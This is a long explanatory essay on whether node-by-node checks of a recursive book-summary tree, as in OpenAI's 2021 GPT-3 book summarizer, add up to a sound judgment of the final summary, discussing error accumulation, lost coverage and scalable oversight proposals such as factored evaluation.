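# Does checking each step of a recursive book summary amount to checking the whole summary?

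## What a summary tree is and what its evaluators see

Recursive summarization condenses a text that is too long to summarize in one pass. A person or a language model summarizes short passages, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the whole text. Together, the summaries make up a *summary tree*. Each summarizing step is a *node*, with some text as its input and a summary as its output. A *leaf* is a node whose input is a passage of the original text. The *root* is the last node, and its output summarizes the whole book. Since 2023, researchers who build such trees by prompting language models have called the technique *hierarchical merging*.

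The tree also lets someone who has not read the book check any one summary against the text it was made from, because that text is short. Whether many such checks add up to a sound judgment of the final summary matters beyond books, because researchers have proposed supervising advanced AI systems by dividing up evaluation in much the same way.

### The dimensions of OpenAI's tree

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe training versions of GPT-3, a large language model, to summarize whole books, mostly novels. They measure their trees in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

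A fixed program cuts the text, aiming for chapter ends and other white space without guaranteeing them, and a random seed shifts the boundaries. Wu and colleagues got substantially different book summaries from different cuts, even with the model's own randomness switched off.

An average book yields about 200 leaves. The program then joins neighboring leaf summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarizes the joined text. This repeats at higher levels with groups of at most eight summaries, or as few as two if little text remains. Most books need three rounds of merging, and a few need four or more.

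| Level | Nodes in a typical book | Input to each node | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First merge | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second merge | about 3 | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| Root | 1 | the 2 or 3 summaries that remain | 384 tokens |

The bottom two counts in the table follow from dividing 20 summaries into groups of eight. Each summary is meant to be 5 to 10 times shorter than its input, with less compression near the top, where there is little left to merge. Two hundred leaves of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, and the root summary has at most 384, so the book shrinks more than 300-fold.

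Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short web post, traces the same process on a shorter work, *Romeo and Juliet*, using OpenAI's public demonstration. The model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words.

A passage from chapter 20 is hard to summarize without any knowledge of chapters 1 to 19. Wu and colleagues therefore put earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree ahead of the text to be summarized, and they call these summaries *previous context*. Depth is the number of steps from the root. For a leaf that covers pages 5 and 6, the model receives the full text of those two pages and the tail end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

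Previous context doesn't reach back very far. The models could take in 2,048 tokens at once, a small window by current standards. A 600-token passage and room for a 128-token summary leave about 1,300 tokens, enough for ten full-length leaf summaries. Those ten cover some 6,000 tokens of the book, or a twentieth of a typical novel, though more would fit if the summaries were shorter. The team also tried supplying the earlier text itself instead of its summaries, but this worked worse, which they attribute to the small window. A node receives nothing from later in the book.

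### Three positions for an evaluator

Once the tree is complete, three people could judge whether its root summary is good. They would all read the same few paragraphs but have very different material to check them against.

A person making a *node judgment* sees that node's summary and its direct inputs. At a leaf, the input is a page or two of the novel. At the root of a typical tree, the inputs are two or three model-written summaries, about 1,100 tokens at most, with none of the novel's text. OpenAI's labelers, the paid workers who supplied the project's human feedback, made node judgments during training.

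A person making a *whole-book judgment* knows the entire book, so they can compare the root summary with it directly. They don't need the intermediate summaries and may never look at them.

The remaining evaluator has only the finished summary, without the book or the rest of the tree. Most readers of summaries are in the same position.

### Accuracy, coverage and coherence

What each evaluator can find out depends on what "good" means. Wu and colleagues' instructions to their labelers name three main criteria, which an invented passage can illustrate. In it, a widow sells her late husband's boat to pay the doctor, and on the way home she buys a ribbon.

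*Accuracy*, which many researchers call *faithfulness*, means that the source supports everything in the summary. "A widow gives her boat to the doctor" is inaccurate because, in the source, she sold the boat and gave him money.

*Coverage* means that the summary contains what matters most in the source and leaves out what matters less. "A widow buys a ribbon on her way home" is accurate but fails on coverage.

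*Coherence* means that the summary is clear and consistent on its own. "She sells it because he needs paying" fails because only someone who has just read the passage can work out who "he" is.

The labelers also had a fourth criterion, abstraction, which mostly concerned the upper levels of the tree. Where possible, a summary should describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. The labelers decided how much weight to give this criterion. They also judged every summary relative to its length, because longer summaries might otherwise have won simply by containing more. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, they were to decide which made better use of its tokens.

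Accuracy and coverage are judged against a source, so the result can depend on which source the evaluator has. The node judge at the root counts a summary as accurate if the two or three summaries below it support it, while the whole-book judge requires the novel to support it. Coherence doesn't involve a source, and labelers were told to ignore the passage when they assessed it. An evaluator with only the finished summary can therefore judge coherence but not accuracy or coverage.

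### Why node judgments would be worth having

Someone who has read the whole book is the obvious person to judge its summary, but that judge needs far more time than one who checks a single node. OpenAI's labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it. Writing the summary for a single node took them 10 to 15 minutes in total, as did a set of three comparisons between model-written summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that the whole-book work takes more than 50 times as long, so the time needed to collect 100,000 pieces of feedback on single nodes would produce at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

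Checking an entire tree takes many hours. At a leaf, a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, 200 leaves take more than 13 hours, as long as it takes to read the novel and summarize it. But 200 people can take one leaf each, and none of them needs to know the plot. A supervisor with less time can check a sample of nodes or, as OpenAI did, train a second model on the labelers' choices to score further summaries in their place.

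OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), points out a smaller benefit too. A reader can trace an event in the final summary back down the tree to the place in the book where it happened.

OpenAI used books as a test case for the general problem of supervising work too large for people to inspect. Software teams now face this problem daily. AI-assisted programming has raised the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) beyond what human reviewers can handle, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Reviewers get tired and skim changes or skip them. Some teams have stopped trying to review code, and the company StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents forbid human review.

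Companies that develop AI face the same pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. A novel is hard to supervise in the same way, because almost anyone can follow it but reading it takes 12 hours.

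### Scalable oversight and factored cognition

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors, who used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Later work stresses people's limited ability more than their limited time. Bodkin and colleagues compare the 2016 definition with a 2022 one by Samuel Bowman and co-authors, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The summary tree mainly addresses the 2016 version of the problem.

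Several proposals in 2018 developed the idea of handling such tasks by breaking them up. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge. In their scheme, *iterated amplification*, a human expert splits a question into subquestions, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer unaided, so the expert has better helpers in the next round. For example, to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, the expert would look at small parts as needed but never at the whole document. Their experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-written program in the expert's role. They say these results do not show whether people can split up real tasks.

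Two more proposals came out the same year. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In *recursive reward modeling*, people evaluate a model's work with help from models they have already trained on easier parts of the job. Wu and colleagues group their book summarizer with these methods and describe it as iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task.

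*Factored cognition* is the more general idea that many workers can do a hard mental task together although each sees only a small part of it. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organization, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may hand up to 100 subtasks to copies of yourself. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that you get their answers at once. If each copy had 100 copies of its own, and so on, which questions would you still be unable to answer?

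In talks in April and May 2018, Ought described a practical version with people in place of copies. Each participant works in an isolated workspace for a short time and knows only the question, its attached material and the answers to any subquestions they ask. One example was the question of why the protagonist of a book crashed the car. The book is too large to include with the question, so the participant gets a reference to it and can pass on references to parts of it.

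*Factored evaluation* applies the idea to judging. Each evaluator judges one step, and some rule combines the verdicts. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of a judge who must decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. Two experts have read an article about it and give opposite answers. The judge hasn't read the article and asks other judges subquestions. They ask subquestions of their own, until someone faces a choice simple enough to settle on local information alone.

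In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider using this idea to supervise AI systems that do safety research. People would check the easier subtasks, and their verdicts would be used to assess the main task. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer has used a scalable oversight protocol in production.

The premise under test is that if every node in the summary tree passes a node judgment, the root summary would also pass a whole-book judgment.

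## The argument that checks at every step are enough, and the conditions it needs

The argument for this premise is by induction. Suppose every leaf summary follows from its passage and every higher summary follows from its inputs. A first-merge summary then follows from a dozen leaf summaries, which follow from a dozen passages, so it follows from those passages. The same reasoning applies to the second merges and then to the root, so the root summary follows from the book.

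The argument needs support to be transitive, meaning that if A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C. This is true of strict entailment, where B cannot be false if A is true. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), which tests whether language models reason transitively, relies on this to derive the correct label for a two-step inference from the labels of its two steps.

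Formal proofs rely on the same property. A reader or a computer can certify a theorem by checking that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines, without understanding the proof's overall strategy. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines the equivalent standard for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. A chain is *hard-sound* if every derived claim follows with certainty from the claims before it. Model-written reasoning often fails this standard, so the paper's method scores each step by probability instead.

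The induction still holds when the summary of a passage in chapter 20 rests partly on summaries of earlier chapters, as long as this previous context counts as an input. Each summary follows from some of the book's text and from summaries written earlier, which themselves follow from the book. No summary depends on a later one, so the argument isn't circular. The evaluator needs to see the context as well as the passage, since either may support a claim.

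*Long Context Scaling* (2025) contains a proof that also depends on order. It shows that a model can answer questions about a long text chunk by chunk if it can handle any single chunk and reads each one after the chunks its evidence depends on. If the order is wrong, the model rereads the text. Each pass settles at least one chunk, so a text of *y* chunks needs at most *y* passes. OpenAI's summary tree makes only one pass, from front to back.

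The induction needs four conditions:

1. Support is strict. Each summary follows from its inputs and isn't merely likely given them.
2. Later text never cancels earlier text.
3. Evaluators check every node and make no mistakes.
4. The property they check is accuracy.

### Support that is only probable

Summaries of novels are full of inferences that the text does not strictly entail. You et al. give the example of Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. An entailment model might give a score of 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run, and most evaluators would accept it.

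Probable support doesn't always carry over from one step to the next, though. Imagine a passage in which Ruth packs a suitcase with her husband's clothes and puts it out in the rain. The leaf summary includes "Ruth packs a suitcase", which strictly follows from the passage. At the next level this becomes "Ruth prepares to leave home". An evaluator who sees only the leaf summary might give that claim a 95% chance of being true, but anyone who has read the passage would put it close to zero.

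*Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (2015) shows that, in general, high values of P(C|B), the probability of C given B, and of P(B|A) put no constraint on P(C|A), which can be anything from 0 to 1. According to *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013), the chain holds for evidence that merely raises a claim's probability if, once B is known, A gives no further information about C. Ruth's case violates this condition because the clothes and the rain, which summarizing removes, give a great deal more information. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed support falls with every step. Four steps lead from a passage to the root, so at 0.85 each, the guarantee is only about 52%.

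Small exaggerations can also add up. In this invented chain, one character's feelings pass through the four levels of a tree:

- Leaf: Clara may resent her brother.
- First merge: Clara resents her brother.
- Second merge: Clara hates her brother.
- Root: Clara wants revenge on her brother.

Each rewording might pass its own check, because dropping "may" looks like a minor edit, "hates" is a stronger word for a similar feeling, and people in novels who hate their brothers often do want revenge. But someone who knew the whole book would reject the last line at once.

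Language models do drift like this when they rewrite each other's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated English text into other languages and back, and the text moved away from the original as small changes in phrasing or fact accumulated. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature (less randomness in the model's choice of words) reduced the effect. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers at the French institute Inria tracked qualities such as positivity and toxicity along chains of models. They warn that biases too small to matter in one output can grow over many steps and pull texts toward the same end state. Drift in a consistent direction is more worrying than random changes, which would partly cancel out. Neither experiment had an evaluator at each step, so they don't show how much drift an evaluator would miss.

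Formal work on summarizing has produced two very different bounds on how fast small losses can grow. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, study a single running summary that a model keeps updating. If each update loses at most some amount ε of the relevant information, then *t* updates lose at most *t* times ε, so four lose at most 4ε. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017) discusses an older rule for merging tallies of common items, which guarantees only that a merged tally has at most triple the error of the tallies that went into it. That guarantee allows the error to triple at every merge, so after three rounds it could be 27 times as large. The 2017 paper fixes this with a tighter analysis. Neither bound applies when an evaluator judges a rewording close enough, because that judgment doesn't quantify the loss.

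### Later text that cancels earlier text

In an invented mystery novel, the colonel drowns in chapter 3 and walks into the dining room in chapter 30. "The colonel drowns" follows from the passage in chapter 3, but the whole book doesn't support it. Logicians call reasoning *nonmonotonic* when new information can overturn an old conclusion, and transitivity also fails in such systems.

A later merge can repair the damage. If a node receives both "the colonel drowns" and "the colonel returns alive", a sensible summary would mention that he faked his death. But in a typical tree, these claims from chapters 3 and 30 would reach the same node only at the root, and only if both survived the merges below. If a lower merge omits the colonel's return, every node can pass its check while the root summary still reports that he drowned.

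Careful wording prevents some of these cases. "The household believes that the colonel has drowned" stays true whatever happens later. OpenAI's guidelines told labelers to mark a reader's uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", which makes a claim much harder for later chapters to overturn. But the labeler has to suspect in chapter 3 that a bracket is needed, and mystery writers work hard to prevent that. The bracket also has to be kept in every merge, whereas Clara's "may" was dropped.

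Recent models may cope with corrections better than this suggests, at least when they can look things up. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on a wide range of tasks while regularly condensing the models' context. One of the benchmarks scatters numbers through a long text and corrects some of them later. Across the benchmarks as a whole, the models lost little or no accuracy. But these were question-answering and agent tasks, not summaries, and the models could reopen the source files whenever they needed to, while a node high in a summary tree has only the summaries below it.

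### Checking 224 nodes without a mistake

A *weakest-link rule* accepts the root only if every node passes. Ought also used this rule in an experiment with film reviews. In a typical tree, the rule requires 200 + 20 + 3 + 1 = 224 correct verdicts.

Suppose that each summary that passes its check has a 0.99 probability of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all 224 summaries in the tree are sound is then 0.99^224, or about 10.5%. If the probability is 0.999, the chance is about 80%. For a 95% chance, no more than about one in 4,400 of the summaries that pass could be unsound.

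Automatic checkers are far below that level at the related task of finding bad steps in written reasoning. A method by You and colleagues averaged 72.1% across four benchmarks, on a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms and where 100% is perfect. They used small models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

Most of a tree's text never reaches the root, which is one reason the 10.5% figure doesn't imply an 89.5% chance of a bad root summary. The 200 leaf summaries can hold 25,600 tokens in total, and the root summary at most 384. If an error's chance of reaching the root equals the share of its level's text that fits in the root, that chance is 1.5% for the leaves, 10% for the first merges and a third for the second merges. Under this assumption, if one node in 100 is unsound, the root contains an error about 7% of the time.

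*RAPTOR* (2024) offers some evidence that errors disappear as a system merges summaries. Its system builds a tree of summaries so that a model can look up information at different levels of detail. One node's summary called two characters sisters, with no basis in the text below it. The researchers reviewed the parent nodes and found that such inventions were generally minor and did not spread to higher layers. But errors about important events are more likely to survive merging, so an invented murder is far more likely to reach the root than a hat of the wrong color. Wu and colleagues report that in their book summarizer, errors from lower levels compound at each merge.

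The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. OpenAI used one model at every level of the tree, so a weakness in that model could cause errors at any level. Labelers agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent, which suggests that a poor summary low in the tree makes the checks above it less reliable. A mistake can also spread from one leaf to the next ten through previous context.

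You et al. call a mistake of this kind a *propagated error*. If a model wrongly writes 5x = 9x − 20, then x = 5 follows validly but is still wrong. Their method therefore checks each step only against earlier claims that were themselves judged sound. An evaluator making a node judgment instead takes the inputs as given. If a leaf's evaluator misses one mixed-up name, the error can lead to a string of false summaries that should each pass their own check.

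A tree is more likely to be free of errors if errors cluster in the same books. For example, at 0.99 per node, 1% of books might have errors at every node and the rest none, so 99% of trees would be error-free. If errors tend not to occur together, an error-free tree is less likely. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances at each node. At 0.999 per node that sum is 22.4%, slightly above the 20% that independence gives. At 0.99 it is 224%, which is no use as a limit because it exceeds 100%. Even a tree without errors can have a bad root summary, if the colonel's return went missing or if the summary leaves out what the book is about.

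### Why coverage has no induction

The root summary can miss what matters most in the book even if every leaf summary contains what matters most in its passage and every merge keeps what matters most in its inputs. An invented novel illustrates this.

The novel has 200 passages of 600 tokens. Each passage contains five separate events, each taking up 18% of its text. The remaining 10% shows a couple growing apart, through details such as a silence at dinner or an unanswered letter. A leaf summary has room for five items.

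| | Share of a passage | Tokens in a passage | Tokens in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single event | 18% | 108 | 108 |
| The estrangement | 10% | 60 | 12,000 |

Each of the 200 leaf summaries rightly leaves out the estrangement, because five other things in its passage take up more space. But across the book, the estrangement takes up about 111 times as much text as any single event, so it is clearly the main subject. No merge node can include it, because no leaf summary mentions it, and the evaluator at the root has nothing to compare the summary with that would reveal the omission.

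Wu and colleagues raise the same worry about small details that together imply a buildup of love or resentment, though each is too minor for a chapter summary. The induction worked for accuracy because a claim that a passage supports stays supported when the passage becomes part of a book, except where later text overturns it, as when a colonel reported dead turns out to be alive. But a detail's importance depends on everything else in the text, so it changes with the size of the text.

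Higher-level summaries can't restore the estrangement either. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) proves that a level of such a hierarchy can't contain more information about a question than the level below if it is made from that level without knowledge of the question. *ConCise* (2026) compares repeatedly rewriting a summary with only adding to notes. Losses build up with each rewrite, assuming the system doesn't retrieve the same facts again later. Jeong and colleagues also note that an omitted detail is permanently lost unless the summarizer sees it again.

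Coverage can also fail when the important material is all in one place. *Randomized Composable Core-sets for Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2015) concerns choosing a limited number of items that together cover as much as possible, when each part of the data can contribute only a few candidates. If the final selection has room for 20 items and each part can contribute five, any method can be left with roughly a quarter of the best possible result when one part holds all the good items, as when a novel reveals everything in its last chapter. Dividing the items at random raises this limit to roughly half, but the passages of a novel are not in random order.

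Some details matter only in combination, such as a birthmark in chapter 2 and a foundling in chapter 30. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) includes a proof that valuing chunks of such evidence separately systematically underestimates the value of the whole. The paper uses this result to explain why performance collapses with small chunks on questions that require combining several facts.

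### Which long tasks can be divided

*Modular Synthesis of Divide-and-Conquer Parallelism for Nested Loops (Extended Version)* (2019) states the exact condition for computing a function on sequences in parts. The result for *x* followed by *y* must depend only on the results for *x* and *y*. Totals and maximums meet this condition, but medians don't. The lists 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 5 have medians 2 and 4, as do 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4, but the combined median is 3.5 for the first pair and 3 for the second. Picking "the five most important things in this text" also fails the condition.

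Database researchers apply a related idea to data summaries, which are small numerical records of large datasets. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) calls a summary *mergeable* if combining the summaries of two datasets loses no accuracy compared with summarizing the raw data together. Some common summaries, including one type of histogram, can't be merged this way without going back to the data. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (2020) uses a stronger version, in which the guarantee must hold after any sequence of merges. Coverage in a summary tree would need this stronger property. Designers of data summaries know in advance which questions people will ask, so they can store whatever a later merge will need.

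*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct treatment of this question for language models. It describes a system in which a planning model splits a long input among worker models and a manager model combines their results. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker returned the second-smallest number in its own chunk, every worker would be right, but the manager still couldn't solve the problem. The planner therefore asks each worker for its *two* smallest numbers. Similarly, leaf summaries that recorded every running subject, and roughly how much of the text it takes up, would keep the estrangement from being lost. But with 128 tokens per leaf, someone would have to know beforehand which subjects to track.

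Xu and colleagues define a system's fidelity as its score divided by the ideal score, and split it into three factors:

$$\rho_{sys} = \rho_{task} \times \rho_{agg} \times \rho_{model}$$

*Task fidelity* is the share of the ideal score that a perfect manager could reach using the best possible worker outputs in the required format. *Aggregator fidelity* measures how close the actual manager comes to that perfect one. *Model fidelity* is the share of the score that remains when the workers' real outputs replace the best possible ones. If "the five biggest items in this passage" is part of the required format, the entire loss in the estrangement example is a loss of task fidelity. Node judgments can reveal faults in the workers and the manager but not in the format.

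They also prove that, for long enough inputs, a divided system of weaker models beats a single strong model that reads the whole input at once. The proof assumes that the strong model's loss grows faster than the length of the input, that the loss per chunk has a fixed upper limit, and that merging adds no more than a proportional amount of loss.

Their experiments on inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a typical novel, fit the theory. Dividing the work helped with summarization, question answering and finding numbers, where length was the main problem for a single model. It failed on a task that required naming a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread across many chunks. Overlapping neighboring chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference in the cases they tried.

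The summarization result is weaker support for the premise than it looks. Xu and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, and the best scores for the three models they tabulate ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 out of 1. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long inputs better. The theorem is also only about which system does better. Loss in their framework is the negative logarithm of fidelity, so if loss grows in proportion to length, fidelity can shrink by a constant factor with every added chunk, just as 0.99 shrinks when multiplied across 224 nodes. A divided system can therefore beat the single model on a long book and still write a bad summary.

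## OpenAI's 2021 book summarizer: labels at each step, ratings of the whole

OpenAI's book project collected both kinds of judgment on one family of models. Labelers judged individual nodes throughout training, and in a final test people who had read the entire books rated the finished summaries. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the training worked, so they didn't set up a clean test of whether a summary that passes at every node also passes as a whole. Their results bear on that question, but they are mixed.

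### Training on one node at a time

Training started with demonstrations. For each one, a labeler read the input to one node and summarized it. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these summaries, a method called *behavioral cloning*.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses in training by imitation. Imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym, since both depart from the human text. It also teaches the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones. Stiennon's team, several of whom later worked on the book project, trained models to summarize Reddit posts by having people compare summaries. Wu and colleagues followed that procedure closely.

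For a comparison, the model writes two summaries of the same input and a labeler picks the better one. The team then trains a *reward model*, a second language model that reads an input *x* and a summary *y* and outputs a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labelers' choices:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

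A labeler should prefer a summary with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the team shifted the scale to give human demonstrations an average score of zero.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The summarizer writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward includes a penalty:

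$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the summarizer in training writes *y*, and π_SFT(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the imitation-trained model it started from. The penalty keeps the summarizer close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge. Wu and colleagues mostly set β to 0.02, so a summary that has become a thousand times more likely since the start of training loses about 0.14 points.

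Drift was a problem when the team tried starting a round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model. At some point, the summaries tended to open with a character's name followed by "reflects". After that, the team always started from the latest imitation-trained model.

Labels for upper nodes are of little use until the summaries below them make sense, so the team began with the *first leaves*, the 10 to 13 passages that open a book. Next they added the merge that combines those leaves, and called the whole group the *first subtree*. Finally, they moved to the full tree, where they picked a random level and then a random node on that level, so the single root came up about as often as all 200 leaves together. They moved on from each stage when they judged the models "good enough" at the earlier tasks.

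Each round of training makes the model write somewhat different leaf summaries, so when it merges them, it is working from text that differs from the text it was trained to merge. Wu and colleagues expected this shift to be worst late in the book and high in the tree, though they did not measure it systematically.

### What the labels left unrewarded

Labelers judged each summary only against the direct input to its node, never against the part of the book that the input covered. At a leaf, these are the same text. At the root, labelers had to treat two or three model-written summaries as true, even if they contradicted each other. The team considered letting labelers consult the original but left that for later work.

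The rule did not fully hold at the start of each book. Labelers usually did all the first leaves in one sitting, which saved time because they already had the earlier pages in mind. Someone judging the tenth leaf had read the nine passages before it in full, while the model had only summaries of them. Wu and colleagues count this as a mistake because people and model were no longer doing the same task. Some of the project's labels thus came from people who knew more than an isolated evaluator would, and those labels are probably a bit better as a result.

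Wu and colleagues' second important choice was to make each node its own *episode*, which in reinforcement learning is the stretch of behavior over which rewards add up. Within a node, the reward arrives once the summary is finished and applies to every word in it, so even the first word gets credit or blame for how that node's summary turns out. No reward passes between nodes, so the first leaf gets no credit or blame for how the book summary turns out. They chose this because their labels were about single nodes.

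Suppose a leaf summary swaps the names of two brothers, and the merge above it repeats the swap. If the leaf's labeler notices, the leaf loses points for one error in one passage. The merge loses none because its input supports it. The training doesn't account for the effect on the book summary, which now has the wrong brother inheriting the house.

Under these rules, labelers would mark down some behavior that would help the final summary. If a leaf summary uses some of its 128 tokens to mention the foundling's birthmark, the detail looks trivial, and the guidelines told labelers to penalize gratuitous small details. The leaf gets no credit when a later merge needs the birthmark. If an input at a higher level wrongly reports that the colonel drowned, and the model drops the claim because it fits badly with everything else, a labeler who has to trust the input would mark that as an important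 omission.

A single episode that covered the entire tree and ended in a whole-book rating would reward both behaviors. But someone would have to read for 12 hours before giving a book its first rating, and training would have to spread that one rating over about 224 summaries. Wu and colleagues leave open whether somewhat longer episodes would help. Longer episodes would let the model practice on more realistic inputs, but the same amount of compute would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score text less like its training data.

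### Forty books and their readers

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. They chose recent books because GPT-3 had not seen them in training. With familiar books, the model mixed in what it already knew. When summarizing a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although that character now had another name. A good summary of a famous book might therefore depend little on the tree.

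Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's summary on a scale from 1 to 7. At 12 hours each, the 80 readings come to about 960 hours, not counting the time spent rating.

The models had either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size had three versions: one trained only by imitation, one with reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one with reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each version wrote three summaries per book.

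Labelers agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is about as high as agreement gets on much shorter texts. For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports around 75% for summaries that address a question about a short passage. The figure for books may be slightly inflated, because the summaries ranged from the output of a small imitation-trained model to that of the best large one, and people agree more easily when the difference in quality is large.

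More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and more than 15% received a 5. Roughly four in five therefore scored 4 or lower. On average, the models' summaries were significantly worse than people's.

Wu and colleagues also print one summary for each overall score from 2 to 6, all by the large model trained on the first subtree. For each score, they chose a book at random from those on which the model had earned that score.

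| Book | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Coverage equals the overall score in four of the five rows. Accuracy tracks the overall score more loosely, and abstraction hardly at all. Five summaries can't prove much, but if readers of whole books do care most about coverage, that weakens the premise, because good coverage at every node doesn't guarantee good coverage of the whole book.

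### Why the whole scored lower than the parts

Ratings of the full-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings on any of the separate tasks in the tree, including the root task, whose output is the book summary. People who checked this kind of text against its inputs rated it higher than people who had read the book did.

Wu and colleagues call this unsurprising, since errors from every level of the tree show up in the final summary. A node's rating reflects only the errors made at that node. This is very likely part of the explanation, but the two sets of ratings also differ in other ways.

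People who had read the whole book could also notice omissions that weren't an error at any step, such as the couple's slow estrangement, which every leaf summary could properly leave out. "Accumulated errors" doesn't describe that case, because no step contained an error. A gap in average ratings can't distinguish it from the case of the swapped brothers.

The readers probably also had a higher standard. They had just written a summary themselves, and they were rating another person's work along with the models'. During training, labelers typically rated model outputs while comparing them with each other. The ratings were meant to reflect absolute quality, but a summary that looks like a 5 next to two other model summaries might look like a 4 next to a good human one.

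Summarizing the whole book is also harder than summarizing at a single node. A node shrinks its text 5- to 10-fold, while the whole tree shrinks a novel more than 300-fold, so even a perfect summarizer that could see the entire book would have to leave out more important material. Labelers were supposed to allow for length, which should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

Finally, the training and test books differed. The training books came from GPT-3's own training data, so the model may have had some help from memory on those nodes and none on the 2020 books. Genre had the opposite effect. Labelers skipped non-narrative books during training, but the 40 test books included six works of nonfiction, which ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating of the model's summaries. Without them, the whole-book average would have been even lower.

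A cleaner experiment would have two people rate the same root summary, one who has seen only the two or three summaries below it and one who has read the book. Any consistent difference between their ratings would then come from what they knew. Wu and colleagues compare averages across different sets of summaries, so the size of their gap is weak evidence of how much a judge misses by seeing only the summaries below.

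Ratings with a lower average can still rank summaries in the same order, just as a strict examiner and a lenient one can give very different marks but rank the students the same way. If node judgments and whole-book judgments are related like that, passing every node doesn't guarantee a good book summary, but developers can still use node judgments to choose between two models or push training in the right direction.

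### Signs that node judgments tracked the whole

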